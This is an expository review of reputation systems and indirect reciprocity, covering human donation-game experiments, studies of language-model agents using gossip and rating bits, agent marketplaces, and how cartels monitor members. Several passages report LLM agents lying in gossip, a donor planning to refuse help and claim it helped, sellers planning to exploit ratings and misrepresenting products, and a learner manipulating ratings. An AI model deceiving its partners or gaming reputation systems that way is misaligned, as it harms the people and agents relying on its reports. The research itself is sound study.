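A published label removes disagreement. A donor who sees a bad label knows that everyone else sees it too, so x is zero and the donor can refuse to help without being misunderstood. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), learning agents sustained all of the leading eight when nearly everyone could see the label and the agents cared enough about future payoffs.

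*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models the issuer as a panel whose members form their own opinions and publish one verdict. In simulations with 50 agents, b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 2%, the best panel always had more than one member, though two were usually enough. Stern judging and simple standing worked best with a strict panel, which labels an agent good only if every member considers it good. Image scoring and shunning worked best with a tolerant panel, which requires only one member to think so. With the right panel, even these two norms supported high cooperation, because an occasional refusal was less likely to set off a chain of further refusals.

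Agents who begin by judging for themselves may start following the panel instead. Under stern judging, this was likely with a strict panel but not with a tolerant one. The first agent to follow a tolerant panel helps almost everyone and gets little in return, and half its peers still label it bad.

Once everyone follows the panel, however, an agent cannot gain by returning to its own judgement. It would sometimes refuse to cooperate with someone who has a good public label, and everyone else would punish it for that. This threat of punishment makes a published label effective, but also hard to challenge when it is wrong.

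Suppose the issuer gives Bob a bad label that Ann knows he doesn't deserve. Under stern judging, she would lose her own good label by helping him, so she is still better off refusing. Under simple standing, she could help him without risking her label. A lenient norm such as simple standing therefore makes an issuer's mistakes easier to correct.

The issuer could also abuse its position. With b = 5 and c = 1, each agent in a fully cooperative population earns four points per round, while an agent with a permanent bad label receives no help and earns nothing. The issuer could therefore demand almost all four of those points each round in exchange for not giving an agent a bad label. Adding panel members gives only partial protection, because any one member can give an innocent agent a bad label on a strict panel or protect a defector on a tolerant one.

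## Which information do people use in experiments?

In most models, cooperation is stable only if observers excuse justified refusals to help, which requires knowing something about the person refused. Experimenters have tested whether people use this information by having them play versions of the donation game for real money.

People respond to a partner's own record. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which Swiss students could pay 2 francs to give someone else 4. Donors knew recipients only by pseudonym but could see all their previous choices. In seven of the eight groups, people who were given money had better records on average than those who were not. *Cooperation through image scoring* replicated this result with six groups of ten.

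Experimenters call a recipient's own past actions first-order information. Second-order information describes how the people the recipient helped or refused had treated others. Subjects in these games see second-order information as raw history rather than a label, so they have to work out for themselves whether a refusal was justified.

### Adding one step of history

*Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) reports an experiment that varied how much information donors saw. In it, 192 students played 14 rounds in groups of 16, and no two students met more than once. In each encounter, the donor could keep $0.25 or give it up so that the recipient received $1.25. In half of the treatments, the donor's sum was $0.75 instead.

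Some donors knew nothing about the recipient. Others saw the recipient's most recent decision as a donor. A third group also saw what the recipient's partner in that encounter had last done as a donor, so they might learn that the recipient had refused someone who had just refused someone else.

| What the donor saw | Helping rate, cost $0.25 | Helping rate, cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 19% |
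| The recipient's last action | About 66% | About 35% |
| That action and the earlier partner's last action | About 87% | About 44% |

The four approximate rates are inferred from Bolton and colleagues' breakdown of giving by recipients' histories, and they exclude encounters where the recipient had no history yet.

When helping was expensive, each additional piece of information raised the helping rate. The six sessions ranked as predicted, which would happen by chance only one time in 90. When helping was cheap, donors who saw only the last action seem to have helped less than those who saw nothing, but with two sessions per treatment the difference could easily be due to chance. The sessions with second-order information again had the highest rates.

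The 75% helping rate without any information is far above the zero that theory predicts for selfish donors. Some subjects may have cared about fairness. Donors also responded to how others had treated them, which requires no public record. With no information and a high cost, 39% helped if they had received help the last time they were a recipient, compared with 12% if they had not.

Donors with second-order information treated recipients as follows:

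| What the recipient had last done | Donors who helped, cost $0.25 | Donors who helped, cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 91% | 66% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 50% | 29% |

Donors treated justified refusals somewhat better than unjustified ones, but the difference was not statistically significant at either cost. They also favoured people who had helped a refuser over people who had refused one, which is the opposite of stern judging.

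Second-order information raised helping towards recipients who had helped, from 69% to 90% at the low cost and from 43% to 60% at the high cost. It hardly changed how often donors helped recipients who had refused, which stayed near 58% at the low cost and 30% at the high cost. Bolton and colleagues credit the rise in cooperation to the opportunity to justify one's actions, but the additional information apparently did not make donors more forgiving of refusals.

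### A player who always refuses

In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) designed an experiment to distinguish image scoring from standing. They studied 23 groups of seven and secretly told one player in each group to always refuse to help.

Under both rules, donors should refuse to help this player, but only image scoring then counts the refusal against them.

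Milinski reports that when donors refused to help this player, others later refused to help them almost as often as image scoring predicted, and much more often than standing predicted. These donors also helped the remaining players more than usual. They would have had no reason to make up for their refusals if they had expected others to excuse them.

Twelve of the groups received first- and second-order information, and the other 11 received only first-order information. The extra information made no obvious difference, probably because all the players had watched every earlier encounter anyway. The comparison is therefore a weak test of the value of second-order information. People who had seen the context of a refusal mostly did not excuse it, which is a more informative result.

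Milinski and colleagues suggested that standing might demand too much working memory, because judging one refusal can mean tracing a chain of earlier ones. Milinski later added that a single missing encounter can make this impossible, but someone with an image score of +15 still has a good score if observers missed a few encounters.

However, these chains are usually short. Under simple standing, an observer can stop at the first person whose last action was to help. If people help 60% of the time, judging a refusal takes about 1.7 further lookups on average. If one encounter in ten is missing at random, observers cannot judge about 16% of refusals. Subjects probably found it harder to remember what six other people had done, and to whom, over 16 rounds. The experiment varied the information available but not the memory load, so it could not test this explanation.

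### Looking up the context

Later experiments let donors look up second-order information on a screen, so they had less to remember. In *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), 160 subjects played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250, and 300 points were worth one euro.

Donors always saw the recipient's last three actions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also click on one of these actions to see what the recipient had known at the time, which was the last three actions of the person the recipient could help. This information was free in six of those groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

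| Second-order information | Decisions in which donors consulted it | Lookups that concerned a refusal | Helping rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | About 55% | 62.5% | 60% |
| 5 points | About 11% | 87.5% | 51% |
| Unavailable | None | None | 48% |

The shares of decisions in the second column follow from Swakman and colleagues' counts. A price of less than two euro cents, one-fortieth of the cost of helping, deterred most lookups.

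The helping rates did not differ significantly, but the experiment had so few groups that it could have missed a moderate effect. Helping declined over time when information was costly or unavailable, but when information was free, it declined only in the final rounds. Players also had little to gain from cooperation, because the benefit was only 1.25 times the cost.

Donors who looked up a recipient's refusal to help responded strongly to how the person refused had behaved. Swakman and colleagues estimate that the odds of a donor helping were about 16 times as high if that person had never helped in the three actions shown as if they had always helped. Donors responded less to whom a recipient had helped. The odds of a donor helping were about 2.8 times as high if the recipient had helped someone who always helped rather than someone who never did.

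The most common strategy among subjects was to consider only the recipient's own actions, even when the context was free. A substantial share also responded to second-order information, and all but one of these subjects did so when the information concerned refusals. Donors consulted second-order information most when a recipient's record was mixed, which suggests that they used it to settle doubtful cases.

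*Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009) used a similar game with 140 subjects. Donors could buy second-order information for a small price and could also pay to hurt a recipient. In one treatment, hurting took 250 points from the recipient, and 45% of the classifiable subjects used image scoring while 25% used standing. In the other, hurting was only symbolic, and the figures were 50% and 25%.

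Using standing did not seem to raise earnings. Among subjects who rewarded helpers but did not hurt refusers, image scorers earned an average of 14.8 points per round when hurting was harmful and 14.3 when it was symbolic, while those using standing earned 13.8 and 11.3. These gaps may be due to chance, but they fit the theory that refusing bad recipients lowers a player's earnings when most observers ignore context.

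In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) let 152 subjects open up to four of ten free items of information about each recipient. Five items showed the recipient's latest actions, and the other five showed how often the people those actions were directed at had helped others. Subjects opened at least one item about these other people in about 61% of decisions, only items about the recipient's own actions in 25%, and nothing in 14%.

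When subjects first learned that a recipient had helped someone, their willingness to help the recipient did not depend significantly on who that person was. When they learned that a recipient had refused to help someone, they were more willing to help the recipient if that person had a poor record.

Some subjects looked first at the record of the person the recipient had faced. If that record was poor, the recipient's own action had no significant effect on the subjects' decisions. Okada and colleagues see this as evidence for the staying norm, which leaves a donor's label unchanged after an encounter with a bad recipient. But the result comes from only 254 of the 6,232 decisions they analysed, so they could have missed a real effect.

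### How outsiders judge a refusal

Players' choices mix their opinion of a recipient with their own strategy and experience. Other researchers have therefore asked people to rate a donor's conduct without playing. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, gave three groups of 200 people different scenarios. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. In another, someone asks a neighbour for personal advice. The third describes a giving game. Ratings could range from 3 to 15, with 9 as the midpoint, and the results imply these medians:

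| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Ratings for refusing to help a bad recipient formed a single cluster in the middle. If some people had followed image scoring and others simple standing, the ratings should have formed two clusters, one low and one high. Yamamoto and colleagues concluded that people withhold judgment on such refusals. If that means leaving the donor's previous label in place, the pattern matches standing, norm L1 of the leading eight. However, a middling rating could also mean that people did not know what to think.

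*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) found a similar pattern among 604 people in Japan. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. The recipient's reputation changed ratings of donors who helped by only about 4 points.

But when Tateishi and Imada asked participants which donors they themselves would give to, the pattern for refusals was reversed. Participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. The question was hypothetical, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the result, but it is a reason to be cautious about using ratings to predict whom people will help.

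Tateishi and Imada also suggest that their participants, unlike Milinski's, may have used second-order information because rating a donor is less demanding than playing the game. This is plausible, but none of these experiments compared the two tasks directly.

### Which limits are human?

Some of these limits need not apply to software. A program with a complete log can compute everyone's current label by starting with everyone labelled good and applying an assessment rule to each encounter in order. For 100 agents who have each acted as donor ten times, this takes 1,000 simple updates. The program can easily store who did what, and an extra lookup takes very little computation, though someone might charge for it.

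People's reluctance to trace the context of a refusal is also weak evidence against coarse labels, because subjects in all of these games saw past actions or counts of them. None of the experimenters gave them a stern-judging or simple-standing label that someone else had kept up to date. A donor with such a label would have had less to process than Milinski's subjects did.

A historical case suggests that people can take context into account when a community keeps track of it. Bolton and colleagues cite the economic historian Avner Greif's research on the Maghribi, eleventh-century Mediterranean traders who exchanged letters about their overseas agents. The traders agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If a known cheat later traded as a merchant, agents who cheated him kept their good reputations.

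Other difficulties could affect software as much as people. A program can't trace a chain through an encounter that nobody recorded. Swakman and colleagues' subjects judged by different standards even when they had access to the same information, and programs that apply different rules to the same complete log will also disagree about who is good.

One human limit, the failure to reason many steps ahead, may have helped cooperation. Bolton and colleagues told subjects that the game would last 14 rounds. A selfish donor has no reason to help in the last round, because no later partner will see it. If everyone expects this, helping in round 13 to earn a good reputation is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Many subjects still helped before the last round, which had the lowest helping rate in 10 of the 12 sessions. Selfish programs that followed this reasoning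 to its end, and expected others to do the same, would never help, however much they knew about one another.

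## Do coarse labels sustain cooperation among AI agents?

Some language models reason back from a known last round and refuse to help from the start. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the donation game and, in one version, told them it would last exactly 36 rounds. Six of the models each helped in at most 2% of encounters, even though each recipient could tell the whole group what the donor had done. The other two, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, helped in 96% and 54% of encounters, respectively.

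Most of the models cooperated when the prompt described the game as endless. In that version, Zhu and colleagues compared written gossip with one-bit signals. Averaged over the eight models, donors helped in 86% of encounters with written gossip, 77% with bits whose meaning everyone knew, and 43% with bits whose meaning nobody had explained.

Vallinder and Hughes had earlier found in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) that cooperation could emerge over successive generations of language-model agents. According to Zhu and colleagues, those agents had central access to information about one another's encounters, their game had a fixed end, and the outcome depended on favourable starting conditions.

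### Written gossip and single bits

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, each group had nine agents running on the same model, with b = 5 and c = 1. Agents alternated between donor and recipient. The researchers stopped the "endless" game after 36 encounters, when every pair had met exactly once and each agent had been the donor four times. They prompted agents to maximise their own total payoff, with each round counting 1% less than the one before.

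Only the recipient saw what the donor did. With gossip, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and posted a message of up to 150 words in a log that everyone could read. In the one-bit versions, the recipient posted a 0 or a 1. Agents either knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, or received no explanation. The table gives the share of encounters in which donors helped, averaged over five runs:

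| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | Bits, no agreed meaning | Bits, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
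| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that bits cannot fully replace written gossip, because messages also convey norms and context. Their results more strongly support the narrower conclusion that bits work poorly when agents have not agreed what the bits mean.

Explaining the reputation bits in the prompt raised o4-mini's helping rate from 20% to 99% without adding anything to the record. In one run without an agreed meaning for the bits, an o4-mini donor refused to help because it saw no reason to expect that a good signal would be rewarded. The recipient then posted a 0, as the convention would have required, but the donor could not count on others to read the bit that way.

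One bit seems to hold enough information to sustain cooperation, since four of the models helped in at least 99% of encounters with one bit. GPT-4o mini's result is weak evidence, because it often helped even when helping was not to its advantage. DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini were more selective, never helping without gossip and almost never helping when the game had a known end.

They also helped more when future payoffs counted for more. In theory, gossip makes helping worthwhile only if a payoff in the next round counts for at least c/b, or 20%, of the same payoff now. When Zhu and colleagues set this figure at 10%, o4-mini helped in 1% of encounters and DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode helped in none. At 50%, o4-mini helped in 97% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 80%.

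The other four models helped less with agreed bits than with written gossip, by 13 to 33 percentage points. With only five runs per condition, these gaps could be due to chance. Each is less than 1.2 times its standard error, and the average gap across all eight models, 8.5 points, is about 1.5 times its standard error. The same four models also varied widely when Zhu and colleagues kept the written gossip but removed either the instructions on finding an equilibrium or the agents' written reflections on past rounds:

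| Model | Written gossip, full set-up | Without equilibrium instructions | Without reflections | Agreed bits, full set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 58% | 100% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 91% | 98% | 47% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 46% | 0% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 69% | 0% | 36% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini helped in at least 94% of encounters in each of the three gossip versions. The shortfall with agreed bits therefore seems to come more from erratic play by some models than from a lack of information.

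All eight models date from 2024 or 2025. Zhu and colleagues did not test the strongest models in public use now, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which are at least a generation newer. If weak reasoning explains the shortfall, the newer models should use agreed bits at least as well as o4-mini did. They may also be better at recognising when cooperation isn't worthwhile.

### What the comparison leaves out

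Zhu and colleagues' experiment had no built-in errors that turned intended help into refusal. Donors in a cooperative group therefore seldom met a known defector, so they had few justified refusals to explain. Written messages would add more information in a group where mistakes are common.

Zhu and colleagues' own theory runs into this problem. They propose an equilibrium in which donors help anyone whom no recipient has reported for defecting, and recipients truthfully report what donors did. For a donor in good standing who meets only others in good standing, helping costs c now, brings b in the next round, and so on in alternation. If γ is the value of the next round relative to this one, the total is

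(γb − c)/(1 − γ²),

which is positive when γ > c/b.

But the proof omits the case where a donor in good standing meets a reported defector. If the donor refuses, as the strategy requires, the recipient truthfully reports a defection, so the donor would do better to help. Plain image scoring has the same flaw, and fixing it in either case requires reports that excuse justified refusals. A written message can do that, and so can a single bit if recipients agree to post a 0 only when a donor refuses someone in good standing.

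Written gossip also gives agents far more to read. After 36 encounters, the log can contain 5,400 words, compared with 36 bits. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that including the whole log in every prompt would not work for large populations, and suggest retrieving only messages about the current partner.

### False praise and self-reports

Some recipients posted false messages although nobody had told them to lie. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to help it. A Qwen3-235B agent condemned a donor who had helped it, and urged others to withhold help.

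Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers who never helped anyone but praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The more capable agents checked public reports against their own experience and discounted the false accusations.

Such checks need several reports about the same agent. A log of bits from different recipients would also allow them, though Zhu and colleagues describe this attack only for written gossip. The checks would be impossible with a single label that each new verdict overwrites, because one false verdict would erase the earlier ones.

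In another test, donors could also post reports about their own actions, true or false, while recipients went on reporting as before:

| Model | Helping rate, recipients' gossip only | Helping rate, donors also report | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 73% | 88% |
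| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues stress that most models kept cooperating, but the average helping rate fell from 86% to 58%, below the 77% that agents achieved with agreed bits alone. One Qwen3-235B donor reasoned that, in the first round, others would not know whether to believe its claim or the recipient's, so it could refuse to help and say it had helped. So a longer record can support less cooperation than a single bit if the extra entries come from the agent being judged.

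### Judging a member of a group

Many tasks involve several agents at once, and a contributor often cannot choose who benefits. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed norms for this case in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, using a public goods game. Three randomly chosen players each decide whether to contribute one point to a pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor R and divides it equally among the three. If R = 2, a player gets back only two thirds of the point it contributes, but each player gains one point overall if all three contribute.

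In Wei and colleagues' model, everyone has a public label, either good or bad. An assessment rule assigns a label in each of 12 situations, because there are two actions, two possible labels for the player and three possible numbers of good co-players. This makes 4,096 possible assessment rules, and there are 64 action rules. They looked for combinations of the two that kept cooperation evolutionarily stable with error rates of 2%.

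When R was 2, Wei and colleagues found 656 such combinations. Contributing is less rewarding when R is lower, and only 128 of them were still stable at R = 1.1. They sum up what these 128 share as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if both co-players are good, and gets a bad label for holding back. A good player should hold back if exactly one co-player is bad, and keeps its good label for doing so.

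These requirements fix five of the 12 verdicts. Each of the other seven can take either value, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms. With only two players, the principle reduces to the features that the leading eight share.

A single bad co-player is reason enough to stop contributing, because nobody can exclude that player from the pool and withholding contributions is the only way to deny it a benefit. This also hurts the good co-player, but waiting until both co-players are bad would let free riders profit while they are still rare. Wei and colleagues call their principle necessary and sufficient for cooperation. That claim is too strong for favourable conditions, since 528 other combinations were also stable at R = 2, though with lower payoffs.

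The principle becomes more demanding as groups grow. If 2% of agents have a bad label, all of a player's co-players have good labels about 96% of the time in a group of three, but only about 83% in a group of ten. Wei and colleagues tested groups of three and four.

Group play can also trap a population in a bad state. In the two-player model with public labels, the share of good agents settles at the same level wherever it starts. In group play, that share has a tipping point under 12 of the 128 norms. Bad agents can regain a good label only in groups with enough good members, so if too few agents are good, almost everyone ends up bad. Wei and colleagues found that this happened only when observers wrongly assigned bad labels much more often than they wrongly assigned good ones.

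They then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in the three-player game. Each model judged every situation 50 times, with the actions called X and Y to avoid loaded words. Given only the basic facts, both models judged contributing good and holding back bad almost regardless of who else was in the group, much like image scoring.

With two longer prompts, the models more often approved of holding back when both co-players were bad. One prompt described what the leading eight have in common, and the other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation without letting free riders benefit. Under these prompts, when exactly one co-player was bad, the models excused a good player for holding back in only a minority of cases.

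Wei and colleagues call the models overly forgiving. That description fits their judgements of players who contributed alongside free riders, but they were harsh on players who withheld contributions to punish a free rider. If such models issued the labels, they would discourage the refusals that keep free riders in check. The study does not measure how much cooperation these judgements would support, because the models only judged described cases.

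### Agents that learn by trial and error

Language models learn ideas about praise, blame and reputation from human text, and Zhu and colleagues note that the cooperation they observed may depend partly on these ideas. Reinforcement learning agents start without them and adjust their behaviour according to the payoffs they receive, so experiments with these agents can test whether labels work without ideas learned from humans.

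Coarse labels can sustain cooperation among AI agents when the norm is fixed in advance. The agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* could sustain each of the leading eight norms, and could also learn each one after starting out by always refusing to cooperate. Each norm was stable if γ > c/b, the same condition as in Zhu and colleagues' theory.

Image scoring also appeared to work, but only because agents always refused bad recipients and learned only whether to help good ones. They could not choose to help a bad recipient to protect their own labels, which is the choice that makes image scoring unstable. Under this restriction, cooperation was stable if γq > c/b. This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition for how widely reputations must be known (q > c/b), with q multiplied by γ to account for patience.

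Learning agents do not always escape mutual defection. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, cite a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which agents with public labels did not learn to cooperate from scratch unless some agents had fixed strategies or the agents received an additional internal reward. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* suggests that results may differ partly because agents that learn from small samples of encounters have more erratic experiences, which can help them escape defection.

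Lin and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the indirect way reputation benefits an agent. Suppose Ann helps Bob, Bob gives her a good rating, and Carl later helps her because of it. An ordinary learning method records Ann's loss from helping at once and her gain much later, with nothing to connect the two. Lin and colleagues' method first uses public behaviour to model how each of the other agents acts and rates people. It then traces through those models how a small change in Ann's conduct would affect her ratings, Carl's response and her payoff.

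Each experiment tested one learner against agents with fixed rules, including simple standing and stern judging. Donors could give any amount between nothing and everything, and ratings could take any value between 0 and 1. In the hardest test, the learner had to decide both whom to help and how to rate others. One of its partners never helped, and the other helped more when its own rating and the learner's rating were high. The paper's method reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Standard methods settled on a single response to everyone, and two of them hardly ever helped.

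Raising its cooperative partner's rating brought the learner more help, so it learned to use ratings to influence others for its own benefit, and any accuracy in those ratings was a by-product.

When each agent met every other agent only once in each role, the payoff fell to 79% of the full-cooperation payoff. The learner still distinguished between recipients when deciding whom to help, but it gave everyone the same rating because it no longer had much to gain from rating carefully. Agents in a community of strangers may therefore be able to use labels but have little reason to supply accurate ones.

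Lin and colleagues studied a newcomer adapting to an established community, so their result does not show that a population of such learners would agree on a norm. Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing that with their unexplained bits, and many of their groups failed.

### Ratings in agent marketplaces

Agents that sell things have more ways to exploit a rating. Zhu and colleagues tested a market with six buyers and six sellers in which buyers posted written reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o mini, the share rose only from 0% to 13%.

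*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a coarser record, a public count of each seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their products, but buyers learned it only after paying. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a high-quality product and $1 for a low-quality one. Passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off.

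Before sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. All of them said they planned to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 63% said they planned to shed a bad reputation by returning under a new identity, and 43% said they planned to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings were visible. In practice, sellers misrepresented the product in about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13%.

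A full history would do little to prevent such cheating. It cannot deter a seller who has no future sales to lose, and a seller who returns under a new name starts with a blank history, just as they would with a blank rating. Lei and colleagues instead let sellers back their claims with a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as high-quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss. Misrepresented sales fell to 14 per run, or 3% of a larger number of sales, and both buyers and sellers earned more on average.

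This remedy requires someone to verify a product's quality when a buyer challenges a claim. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied a platform that cannot verify anything and receives only complaints, some of them mistaken. The sellers ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older or smaller than today's strongest models. They wrote listings from incomplete product information. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false, even though they were instructed to be honest.

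Yang and colleagues condensed each seller's record into a single score, r, between 0 and 1. If a share D of customers complains, the score falls by

k(1 + 3.6r) × max(0, D − 0.075),

where k sets the overall strength of the penalty. The allowance of 7.5% protects honest sellers, about 5% of whose customers complain by mistake. The term with r makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as severe for sellers with high scores, because their customers are less suspicious and complain less often when cheated. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. Without the allowance, they lost 11%.

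The penalty protected buyers by reducing the sales of low-scoring sellers, but on its own it hardly changed what sellers wrote. Sellers became more honest only when a fall in their score also triggered a short reminder to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. The reminder did not mention honesty or false claims. When it stayed in the seller's memory, the share of false claims fell by roughly 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. A generic note sent at the same moments had no such effect.

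Explaining the rule was not enough either. When the prompt stated in every round that false claims would lower the seller's score and then its sales, many sellers mentioned this in their reasoning, but about half of their added claims were still false. Equilibrium models assume that agents understand how their conduct affects their labels and act accordingly. These sellers could often explain the connection, but most acted on it only after their score fell and they were prompted to consider why.

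## What must cartel members know about one another?

Sellers in a marketplace can also agree not to compete. Because they deal with one another repeatedly, they can punish a cheat themselves instead of relying on strangers. But they may find it harder to see what a partner has done. In the donation game, the recipient knows whether the donor helped, but a firm can break a price agreement with a secret discount, and its partners may notice only that their own sales have fallen.

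To collude, members have to agree on terms, notice when someone breaks them, work out who it was, and punish. Each task needs different information:

| Task | What members need to know |
|---|---|
| Agree on terms | Enough about demand and costs to set prices or divide up customers |
| Notice a departure | Something that changes when anyone cheats, such as the market price or a member's own sales |
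| Identify who departed | Something that changes differently depending on who cheats, such as each member's sales |
| Punish | When to start and stop, and whom to target if the punishment falls on one member |

Members don't always have to talk to agree on terms. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives examples of markets where firms can earn collusive profits without communicating, and of others where they need to communicate to do so.

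Members also don't need to be certain of catching a cheat. Suppose two firms split a monthly profit of 10 equally, and one of them can secretly undercut the other and take all 10 for a month. If the other notices, the agreement ends and neither firm earns anything from then on. For a firm that values each month's profit at 90% of the previous month's, cheating gains 5 and risks future profits worth 45. Cheating therefore pays only if the other firm has less than about an 11% chance of noticing.

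### Secret discounts

The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that firms will break a collusive agreement if they can do so secretly. Rivals who can't see a discount have to infer it from its effects, such as an unusual loss of customers.

A firm can more easily detect that a rival is luring away its customers when it has many small customers than when it has a few large ones. Suppose 80% of a firm's customers normally return each month, each deciding independently. With 100 customers, the firm expects 80 to return, but the number typically varies by about 4. If a rival lures away 5% of those 80, the firm loses 4 customers and will probably blame chance. With 10,000 customers, it expects 8,000 to return, with a typical variation of only 40. A 5% loss is then 400 customers, which is very unlikely to be chance.

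Stigler concluded that collusion is easiest to police when nobody has to make such inferences. His example was government purchasing by sealed bids, where officials open the bids in public and name each bidder and its price.

### When members see only the market price

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could survive if its members saw the market price but not one another's output. In their model, firms agree to limit output, but a low price might mean either that someone has cheated or that demand is weak. The members therefore start a price war whenever the price falls below some trigger, and return to the agreement after a fixed time.

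Suppose that, for the two firms in the earlier example, weak demand pushes the price below the trigger in 5% of months, and cheating raises that share to 30%. If firms earn nothing during a price war, the shortest war that deters cheating lasts eight months. On average, the firms then spend 8 of every 28 months in a price war, and the agreement is worth about 20% less to them than if they could see each other's output.

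This happens even though nobody ever cheats. Both firms understand that weak demand caused the low price, but they still have to start a price war, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) explains why a cartel benefits from evidence about which member cheated. When firms sell identical goods and see only the market price, they can't tell whether extra output came from Ann's firm or Bob's. The cartel can only punish both, which wastes profit. If the evidence points to Ann, even imperfectly, the cartel can punish her by shifting part of her future sales to Bob, which hardly changes its total profit.

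Fudenberg and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, very patient players can get close to any mutually beneficial outcome if they can statistically distinguish one player's departures from another's using what they observe. Members can therefore sustain a cartel when they see only a total, but information about individual members lets them avoid much of the cost of collective punishment.

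### When publishing prices helped the sellers

In 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Sellers had been posting rigid list prices while giving customers confidential discounts that averaged more than a quarter of the list price. The authority hoped buyers would use the figures to shop around.

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) examines 18 production sites for which the authority published the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months late. Between January and October 1994, average prices for the two grades of concrete rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%.

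The clearest change came around Aarhus, where four plants supplied nearly the whole local market. Prices rose by 20% to 25% between April, when the first figures appeared, and July. The largest discounts disappeared, and plants' prices, which had varied by up to 30% around their mean, varied by only 2% to 4% by the end.

The recovery in construction at the time explains little of the increase. Concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and even in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages were flat and cement became cheaper. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the sites, and in Northern Jutland, where the sites were too far apart to compete much. This is what one would expect if publication raised prices by letting close rivals watch each other.

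The study had no comparison regions and no prices from before January 1994, because the authority refused to release its earlier data. The authority stopped publishing the figures in 1996, noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

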